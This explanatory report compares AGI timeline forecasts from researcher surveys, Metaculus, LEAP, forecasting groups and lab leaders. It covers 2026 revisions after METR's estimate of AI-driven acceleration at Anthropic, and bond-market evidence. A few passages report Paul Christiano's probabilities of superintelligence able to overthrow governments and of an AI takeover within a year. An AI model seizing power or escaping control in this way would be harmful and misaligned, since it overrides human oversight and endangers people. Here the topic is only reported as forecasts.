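A mismatch in probability is the easiest to fix, because it only takes arithmetic. LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts put the chance of that at 80%. Let c be this chance, and let G(t) be the chance that AGI arrives by year t if it arrives before 2100 at all. The overall chance by year t is

F(t) = c × G(t)

so the overall chance reaches p in the year when G(t) equals p / c.

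The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% when G(t) is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute published three points on the experts' curve: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points puts 62.5% halfway between them, in 2057 or 2058. The overall chance reaches 25% when the curve is at 31.25%, a quarter of the way from 2039 to 2050, or about 2042. There is no 90% date this century, because the overall chance is only 80% by 2100.

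This calculation treats medians of separate answers as if they formed one person's curve. An expert who doubts that AGI will arrive this century may also expect it late if it does, and the published medians don't show how often experts hold both views. The true 50% date could easily be a few years before or after 2057.

No formula converts a date for one milestone into a date for another, but a 2018 survey indicates how much the choice of milestone can change the date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports answers from 164 people at three AI conferences, who were asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at the level of a typical person or better. The median forecasts for a 50% chance of reaching these milestones were 10, 25 and 50 years away. Going from 90% of tasks to 99% added 25 years,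 even though the same people gave both answers. Two sources whose AGI dates are 25 years apart may therefore expect the same progress in AI and differ only on how many tasks a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

Matching the dates of the forecasts usually means choosing the closest pair available. Close dates matter most when opinions are moving fast or changing direction. The forecasting company FutureSearch compared the timelines of prominent forecasters and found that during 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reversed direction in early 2026 and moved theirs earlier too. Comparing one person's forecast from December 2025 with another's from April 2026 may therefore show a difference even if the two agreed all along.

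### Surveys from 2006 to 2015

Early surveys of researchers gave surprisingly similar dates. In all seven surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for probabilities, the median 50% date fell between 2035 and 2050, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). In one, Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI and got a median of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test. Müller and Bostrom's combined median was also 2040, for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their group medians ranged from 2040 among people at AGI conferences to 2050 among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

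The agreement between these samples is less impressive because both included people interested enough in AGI to attend a conference about it. Such people made up all of Baum's sample and 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents.

Other groups gave later dates. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, the median answer was more than 50 years, or after 2056. A 2005 survey of 26 technology experts, few of whom worked in AI, had a median of 2085. But neither survey asked for a probability, and both used demanding milestones. The AI@50 question was when computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", which is much harder than doing most jobs about as well as a typical person. The AI@50 median is at least 16 years later than in the surveys with a median of 2040, but it isn't possible to tell how much of that gap comes from the people surveyed and how much from the question.

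### Predictions that people volunteered

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions that had appeared in print or online since 1950, rather than survey answers. Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the year the probability reached 50% if someone gave probabilities. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

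Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that experts' timelines were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column showing who was an expert, only one for predictions based on "expert authority" (roughly, those that relied on an expert's intuition without giving further reasons). That column had 62 entries, the same as the supposed number of experts. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others had therefore been counted as experts for some of their predictions and as non-experts for others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake.

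Sorting people by their actual work gives a different result. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses an edited version of the same dataset, with duplicates and some unsuitable entries removed. For predictions made since 2000, the median years by which people implied that human-level AI was more likely than not were:

- 2033 for researchers working on AGI
- 2051 for other AI researchers
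- 2031 for futurists
- 2101 for everyone else

Experts differed from non-experts, and people trying to build AGI expected it 18 years earlier than others in AI. The last two groups had only six people each, so their medians are very uncertain.

The correction also changes the evidence for the popular joke that AGI is always twenty years away. When Armstrong counted the predictions again by group, 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The 54% represents only seven of the 13 AGI researchers in the dataset. The "moving horizon" that Sarma and colleagues describe may be mostly a habit of people who work on AGI or write about the future.

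Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. These data don't support another theory, that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying.

Volunteered predictions are also earlier than survey answers from similar people. AI Impacts compares the two in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which commissioned the original collection. The median prediction from AI researchers interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel was 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers' public statements. The AGI conference attendees Baum surveyed gave dates seven years later than AGI researchers' public statements, but the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave dates two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the overall difference at roughly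 a decade, and says it did not try to control for most variables.

The difference probably arises because people with surprising views are keener to publish them. It may really be larger than a decade, because the dataset records a prediction that AI will exist by 2060 as 2060, even if the person who made it would give even odds of AI by 2035. When an executive in an interview gives a date ten years earlier than a researcher survey, some of that gap would probably exist even if executives and researchers held identical views.

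### From 2016 to 2020

In 2016 the researchers surveyed for ESPAI gave a 50% date of 2061 for HLMI, later than in any of the seven earlier surveys that asked for probabilities. Much of the difference may come from the stricter milestone.

The late-2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* went back to an easier milestone: machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. The survey team reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method and got 2058, so the dates had hardly changed.

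However, an easier milestone should have produced an earlier date. Researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic in those three years, with the new definition hiding the change. When the team asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original question again, their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. That fits with greater pessimism, but the sample was too small for the shift to be statistically significant.

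The 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues used almost the same milestone as the 2019 survey, 90% of paid tasks. Its median of 25 years implies 2043, 17 years earlier than the 2019 survey's 2060. The 2018 survey used only the fixed-probabilities format. The 2019 survey used both formats, and respondents who got fixed probabilities gave waits 57% shorter than the others did. More than a quarter of the 2018 respondents also came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave earlier dates. Question format and recruitment could easily account for all 17 years.

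At this point, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI later than researchers did. 80,000 Hours reports that as recently as 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away, or about 2070. The ten-year gap is small compared with waits of 40 and 50 years, and it may come from different definitions. A researcher could expect machines to do 90% of paid tasks some time before one system passes every Metaculus test.

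### Early 2023

In an update published in January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, a 50% chance by 2041 and a 90% chance by 2163. The gap between its 50% date and researchers' estimates depends heavily on which survey is used. Samotsvety's date is 19 years earlier than the 2060 that ESPAI respondents gave in the summer of 2022, but only six years earlier than the 2047 given in the October 2023 survey.

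Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast is better compared with the October 2023 survey, although the summer 2022 survey was a few months closer in time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the summer survey but before Samotsvety's forecast.

The remaining six years don't show much disagreement. HLMI is a harder milestone than the Metaculus definition that Samotsvety used, which could explain the later date even if both groups had the same outlook. Samotsvety's 80% interval for its 50% date ran from 2030 to 2053, which includes the researchers' 2047. The two groups' 10% dates were a year apart, at 2026 and 2027.

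### January 2025

At the start of 2025, the published dates for a 25% chance of AGI ranged from 2026 to 2047. The 80,000 Hours review gave 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for Samotsvety and about 2032 for AI researchers. For the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, it gave 2047 in one part and 2048 in another.

This 21-year spread overstates the disagreement at the time, because only the first two dates, which are one year apart, are from January 2025. The researchers' date was 15 months old, Samotsvety's was two years old and the superforecasters' was from 2022. 80,000 Hours expected researchers to give earlier answers if asked again.

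Company leaders' and researchers' dates were six years apart at the 25% level, and perhaps closer after allowing for the age of the survey. The comparison is uncertain because the leaders' figure isn't based on a clear definition. The gap may have been much wider at the 50% level, but there is no comparable figure for the leaders.

### Late 2026

By December 2026 the Metaculus median for AGI was April 2030, 20 years before LEAP's 2050. The gap grows to about 27 years when the probabilities are matched, because LEAP's unconditional 50% date is about 2057. Comparing forecasts made at the same time narrows it a little. LEAP's experts answered in April and May, when the Metaculus median was probably between its February value of 2033 and its October value of November 2030. A fair estimate of the gap in spring 2026 is about 25 years.

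Different definitions could explain a good part of the 25-year gap. Only LEAP requires a commercial product and the panel's agreement, so AI that passed the Metaculus tests might still be years from satisfying LEAP, even though only Metaculus requires robotics.

Another pair of forecasts suggests that differing definitions of AGI don't explain the whole gap. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 24 to 28 years earlier than the median LEAP's experts gave that spring, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland used a higher threshold, the level of the top human experts rather than the 90th percentile. LEAP's requirements on cost, commercial availability and agreement would have to add more than two decades to account for the difference. They seem more likely to add a few years, so most of the disagreement probably doesn't come from definitions.

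Superforecasters' dates are no longer far from the experts', and in LEAP their median was only three years earlier. This is the cleanest comparison available, since both groups answered the same question in the same weeks. Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the LEAP superforecasters' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 25% chance for about the same year. The definitions and many of the people were different, but superforecasters' forecasts seem to have moved earlier, though by much less than Metaculus forecasts.

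Laboratory leaders gave even earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In 2026 the leaders mostly named years between 2026 and 2029.

### "AGI 2027"

Benaich's two-word prediction in the State of AI Report gives a date 30 years earlier than LEAP's unconditional median. Benaich included no probability or definition, so there is no good way to tell how much of that gap is real disagreement.

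The record of Benaich's State of AI report is a poor basis for estimating the probability of "AGI 2027". Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a strict hit rate of 48%. That would give "AGI 2027" a nearly even chance if it were a typical prediction, but none of the 69 was about AGI arriving. Most concerned things that happen every year in some form, such as a company's takeover or a new model's score. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were clear hits.

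Benaich (2026) gives some hints about his definition of AGI in *The State of AI Report 2026*, an essay launching the report. He thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment", referring to OpenAI's 2019 model, which could write passable paragraphs but not much more. Someone who believes that is unlikely to expect a robot to assemble model Ferraris within a year, so his AGI probably doesn't include physical work. He also writes that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "remains to be demonstrated". Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, so he has the same incentives that might lead an executive to name an early date.

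A prediction of "AGI 2027" could be ordinary or extremely bold, depending on which milestone the person means. Metaculus forecasters gave "weakly general AI" a 50% chance by September 2027, so someone who means that milestone is close to their view. Someone who means LEAP's milestone is predicting something the experts gave well under a 20% chance.

The deadline is also vague, because the report comes out each October with grades for the previous year's predictions. Benaich may have to judge this one with almost three months of 2027 left.

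### What the public expected

Polls have rarely asked the public for an AGI date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh did so in a survey published in 2018, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. He asked the same question about HLMI of 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 people who had read an online article about Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players. The median answers were 2065 and 2061 for the two expert groups and 2039 for the readers.

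The difference of 22 to 26 years may well come from Walsh's sample. People who choose to read about a machine beating poker professionals, and then answer a survey about AI, are probably more impressed by AI than the average person. The difference can't come from the milestone or the probability, because Walsh asked everyone the same question.

LEAP's surveys of the general public suggest the reverse order. The spring 2026 results don't include the public's date for AGI, but they include one for a narrower milestone based on the work of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster answered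 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The three groups were much closer on the near future. For the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, the public's median was three hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The public then expected the horizon to take about another decade to grow from three hours to eight, while the experts expected about three years. The public's average forecast for AI's social impact in 2040 was also lower, at 7.25 on Silver's scale compared with the experts' 8.06, and it had barely changed in nine months.

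Walsh's readers weren't a representative sample of the public, and no one seems to have asked representative samples the same AGI question years apart. These two surveys therefore don't show that the public has gone from expecting AI sooner than experts to expecting it later.

### The dates side by side

In this table, LEAP's dates include the adjustment for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. The other dates are as published or calculated from a published number of years. The last column gives the approximate time from the forecast to the 50% date.

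| Forecast made | Who | Milestone | 25% date | 50% date | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | People at AI@50 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 (no probability asked) | Over 50 |
| 2009 | People at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | – | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Most professions, at a typical person's level | – | 2040 | 28 |
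| 2016 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | Every task, better and more cheaply | – | 2061 | 45 |
| Published 2018 | Readers of an article about AI | HLMI | – | 2039 | About 21 |
| 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 90% of paid tasks | – | 2043 | 25 |
| 2019 | AI researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 | 41 |
| 2020 | Metaculus forecasters | Four tests, including robotics | – | About 2070 | 50 |
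| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | As Metaculus | 2047 or 2048 | – | – |
| January 2023 | Samotsvety | As Metaculus | About 2029 | 2041 | 18 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | Every task, better and more cheaply | About 2032 | 2047 | 24 |
| January 2025 | Company leaders | Unclear | 2026 | – | – |
| January 2025 | Metaculus forecasters | Four tests, including robotics | 2027 | About 2031 | 6 |
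| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Top experts' level at virtually all cognitive tasks | – | About mid-2029 | 3 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation | About 2042 | About 2057 | 31 |
| October 2026 | State of AI Report | None given | – | "2027" (no probability) | – |
| October 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Four tests, including robotics | March 2028 | November 2030 | 4 |
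| December 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Four tests, including robotics | – | April 2030 | 3 |

Around 2020, researchers and Metaculus forecasters both expected to wait four or five decades for AGI. In 2026 the LEAP experts still expected to wait 31 years, about as long as Baum's respondents did in 2009, while Metaculus forecasters expected to wait only three or four. The ratio between the two groups' waits has grown much more than the difference in years, and the order has reversed, so forecasters now give earlier dates than experts.

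Medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. Murphy and colleagues found that, across LEAP's questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Adamczewski recommends publishing two points on a group's curve instead of only its median year, so that readers can see some of this uncertainty.

Comparing the chances of AGI by a given year also avoids relying on medians. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 75% chance by October 2036. LEAP's experts gave it only about a 20% chance by the end of 2039, three years later. Both groups were very unsure of the year, but their forecasts for the 2030s still differed widely.

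## Which sources moved first after capability jumps

Metaculus forecasters brought their median date for AGI forward by about 40 years between 2020 and December 2026. AI researchers brought their 50% date for HLMI forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. A capability jump is a model release or result that shows AI doing something many observers had expected later. There is fairly good evidence that forecasters reacted to one such jump, in 2022, before researchers and journalists did. For most other jumps, the available forecasts are too far apart in time to show who moved first.

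### How to test for a lead

The basic test compares each source's last forecast before a dated event with its first forecast afterwards. If they differ, the source changed its mind at some unknown point in between. Source A certainly moved before source B only if

date of A's first new forecast ≤ date of B's last old forecast

Suppose a forecasting platform's median moves to an earlier date in March. If a June survey still gives the old date and the next survey, a year later, gives a new one, the platform moved first. But if the last survey with the old date was in January, its respondents could have changed their minds in February, and there is no way to tell which source moved first.

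Metaculus updates its median daily, so changes in it are easy to date. Changes in ESPAI's results are much harder to date because its first two waves were six years apart and later waves have been about 14 months apart. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, and Anthropic released its first two Claude models, so comparing the two waves can't isolate the effect of any one release.

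Survey results also take time to come out. AI Impacts published the results of its October 2023 survey after about three months, but took about 21 months to publish those from December 2024. In the summer of 2026, its latest published results were therefore almost three years old. This delay can make researchers seem slower to change their minds than they are.

Individual forecasters choose when to publish, and those who have just changed their minds have more to write about than those who haven't. A list of published revisions will therefore overstate the share of forecasters who changed their timelines.

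### From AlphaGo to GPT-4

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, too early to test which sources moved first. AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI later that year, and the closest earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's, was about three years old and used a much easier milestone.

Neither the ESPAI surveys nor Metaculus shows a lasting shift after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 came between the first two ESPAI waves, and the HLMI date moved by only one year between them. Metaculus's main AGI question was new in 2020, but the site had an older one on whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the older question's probability went up and down until early 2022.

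The spring of 2022 is more informative. In April and May, Google introduced the language model PaLM, OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind introduced Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose steeply and almost continuously from January to June. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from June to August and got nearly the same HLMI date as in 2016. The researchers' large shift came between that survey and October 2023, so Metaculus forecasters seem to have moved first.

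There are two reasons for caution. The Metaculus rise began in January, about three months before these releases, so something else must have started it. Researchers may also have changed their views more than the ESPAI dates suggest. They may have become more pessimistic by 2019, as a small follow-up survey suggested, and then more optimistic again by summer 2022.

After ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the Metaculus probability climbed again, and by the autumn of 2023 it was consistently above 95%. Researchers' dates had also moved by October 2023, but they could have changed at any time in the previous 14 months, so the survey doesn't show whether researchers changed their minds later than everyone else. Forecasters certainly published first, as Samotsvety's new dates came out in January 2023, a year before the ESPAI results.

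The human-level AI question is of little use for later events, because a probability above 95% has almost no room to rise.

### Reasoning models, a slower year and coding agents

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Most of the forecasters FutureSearch tracked gave earlier dates in early 2025 than in 2023, but that period also included GPT-4 and other developments. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date later, from 2027 to 2028, in February 2025. ESPAI's December 2024 wave was well timed to measure researchers' reactions, but its results came out in about September 2026, when reasoning models were no longer new.

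These are the Metaculus medians for the main AGI question:

| Reading | Median | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| January 2025 | About 2031 | 6 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| Late October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 4 years |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | 3 years |

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their AGI dates later during 2025, as the median did, according to FutureSearch. No single disappointing release marks the start of this change, so there is no event against which to compare when each source moved.

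Major model releases don't reliably move the median AGI date on Metaculus earlier. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and compared the median 15 trading days before each date with the median 15 trading days after it. The median moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13, a split that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had presumably expected most of the releases, and a model that is better than the last one but worse than they expected is a reason to forecast a later date.

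Newspapers covered Kokotajlo's later AGI dates in January 2026, just before forecasters began moving their dates earlier. Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who changed their date between January and April moved it earlier. FutureSearch credits rapid progress at Anthropic, including in its coding agents. The AI Futures Project announced its own move to earlier dates on 2 April. In LEAP, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI's social impact by 2040 had also risen by the spring, though the panel has no previous AGI date for comparison.

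FutureSearch's author also admitted to having a fair idea of the direction of the next update. A consistent forecaster shouldn't, because

probability today = average of the probabilities she expects to hold later

If a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance today but is sure that new evidence will raise it to 40% or 50%, she should already be above 40%. Metaculus forecasters and the AI Futures Project both gave earlier dates in the following months. A steady series of moves in one direction can happen by chance, but it can also mean that forecasters are updating too slowly.

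### METR's estimate

The first big surprises of autumn 2026 came in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem that its AI had solved in 88 hours, and in October it released hundreds of other results. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites these results as a main reason for changing his mind about superintelligence.

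The laboratories were also publishing figures on how much AI was helping their own researchers. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Later that month Anthropic estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that its progress had sped up at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

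*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by the evaluation group METR on 5 November 2026, moved forecasters more than any other report. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A small METR team had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on unreleased models.

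The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

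These figures are less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it.

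A doubling may not sound dramatic, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report. Researchers contribute to progress by finding better algorithms, while the growth of training compute hadn't sped up. For overall progress to double, algorithms must therefore improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

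speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiment compute)

If experiment compute doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up four to nine times, which is the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. It is encouraging that these last two figures are close, but the calculation depends heavily on labour and compute being equally important, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

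### The forecasters' revisions

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They focus on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. By November all the authors thought it would probably happen during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

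They named METR's report as their biggest single reason. They estimated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

This surprise depends on METR's guess about the share due to AI. If the share were 50%, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.45. If the share were 80% but the overall speed-up were 1.4, which is what METR found when it included other laboratories' models, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.32. That is just above the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

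Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. The February date is probably the weakest, because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just proved seriously wrong. They hadn't settled on what went wrong, and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

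The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his revision on 13 November. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI had done well at, because both have many problems with easily checked answers and both reward persistence and combining known ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful new mathematical questions. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that laboratories care more about better models than about new theories.

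Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and had recently joined its board, gave the most alarming numbers. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* on 16 November, he gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year, unless developers slowed down. He gave no earlier figure for exactly this event, so it isn't clear how far his estimate moved.

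These revisions weren't independent. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay. Patel wrote significant parts of his with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's interview had pushed him further towards shorter timelines. Counting each revision as a separate expert changing their mind would mean counting the same METR report, and some of the same arguments, several times.

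### The sceptics

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the revisions but found it strange that people were surprised, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration for months. He wrote on 9 November that he had already made his own big revisions. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

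He has a point about timing. Anthropic had published its estimate of at least 1.5 in September, and METR's reviewers had apparently seen even earlier data in private. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Still, it can be reasonable to react more to an outside evaluator than to a company describing its own success.

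The researcher Ege Erdil remained much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate with Kokotajlo from 27 November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Neither considered this a huge difference. Their expected dates alone, 2027 for superintelligence (Kokotajlo) and 2040 for full automation (Erdil), would probably make the disagreement look much larger.

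Other objections came from people who use AI at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who said that progress looked nothing like this in his own job. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Patel could still be right about laboratories even if the reader is right about his job, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and most jobs include a lot of other work.

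### The headlines and Metaculus

News of the estimate itself travelled very quickly. AP (2026) had a story out on the day METR published. Stories about what the estimate meant for timelines took longer:

| Date in November 2026 | Publication | Days after METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AP's story on the estimate | 0 |
| 6 | Cotra's essay | 1 |
| 10 | AI Futures Project's new forecasts | 5 |
| 13 | Patel's essay | 8 |
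| 16 | Patel's interview with Christiano | 11 |
| 19 | Defense One's story on superintelligence | 14 |

The headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, continued "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" but gave no probability. Only five weeks earlier, Auton AI News had reported that Kokotajlo was pushing his AGI forecast back to 2034.

Journalists also had several numbers from Christiano to choose from, which can all be true because they are for different events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the chance of a takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quoted "maybe 20 percent" for a broader set of disasters that included collateral damage. The one-in-three figure was for the existence of a sufficiently powerful superintelligence.

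Wilkins opened the story by giving even odds of avoiding an AI takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano, quoted further down, gave those odds if AI is developed as fast as possible, and set no deadline. The deadline in the opening came from a different forecast.

Metaculus forecasters reacted less dramatically. Their median moved about seven months earlier between late October and early December, or roughly five months per calendar month. From February to late October, it had moved about three to five months per calendar month, depending on where in 2033 the February median fell. The METR report may have sped up the shift slightly, but these two readings don't show a jump or separate the report's effect from that of other AI news in those six weeks. Old forecasts that haven't been updated also slow changes in the community prediction, and Manifold's copy of the question has too few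 traders to show whether the report had an effect.

### What bond markets show

Forecasts on Metaculus cost nothing to make, so economists have looked for signs of changing beliefs in the much larger market for US government bonds. A standard theory predicts that news of approaching AGI should raise interest rates. If investors expect to be far richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now, and the same is true if they expect to be dead. With less saving, the government has to pay more to borrow. In simplified form,

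long-term interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. An extreme outcome means either human extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter.

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell on average around 30 AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Yields showed no statistically significant change around the other 13.

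If the simplified theory is right, investors took each release as bad news for growth or as a sign that an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) was less likely. With γ set to 2, the average release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that estimate would have fallen by 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year. This is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also treat the model's assumptions as implausible.

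They discuss several other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the buyers of safe bonds worse off even as the economy grows. It may also enrich people who save most of what they gain, whose savings would push interest rates down. Finally, faster growth may make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue for this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* and calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

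The evidence for a link to AGI forecasts is also mixed. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) analysed 47 releases, including many open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta's and DeepSeek's releases to their own sample, the pattern they had found weakened but did not disappear.

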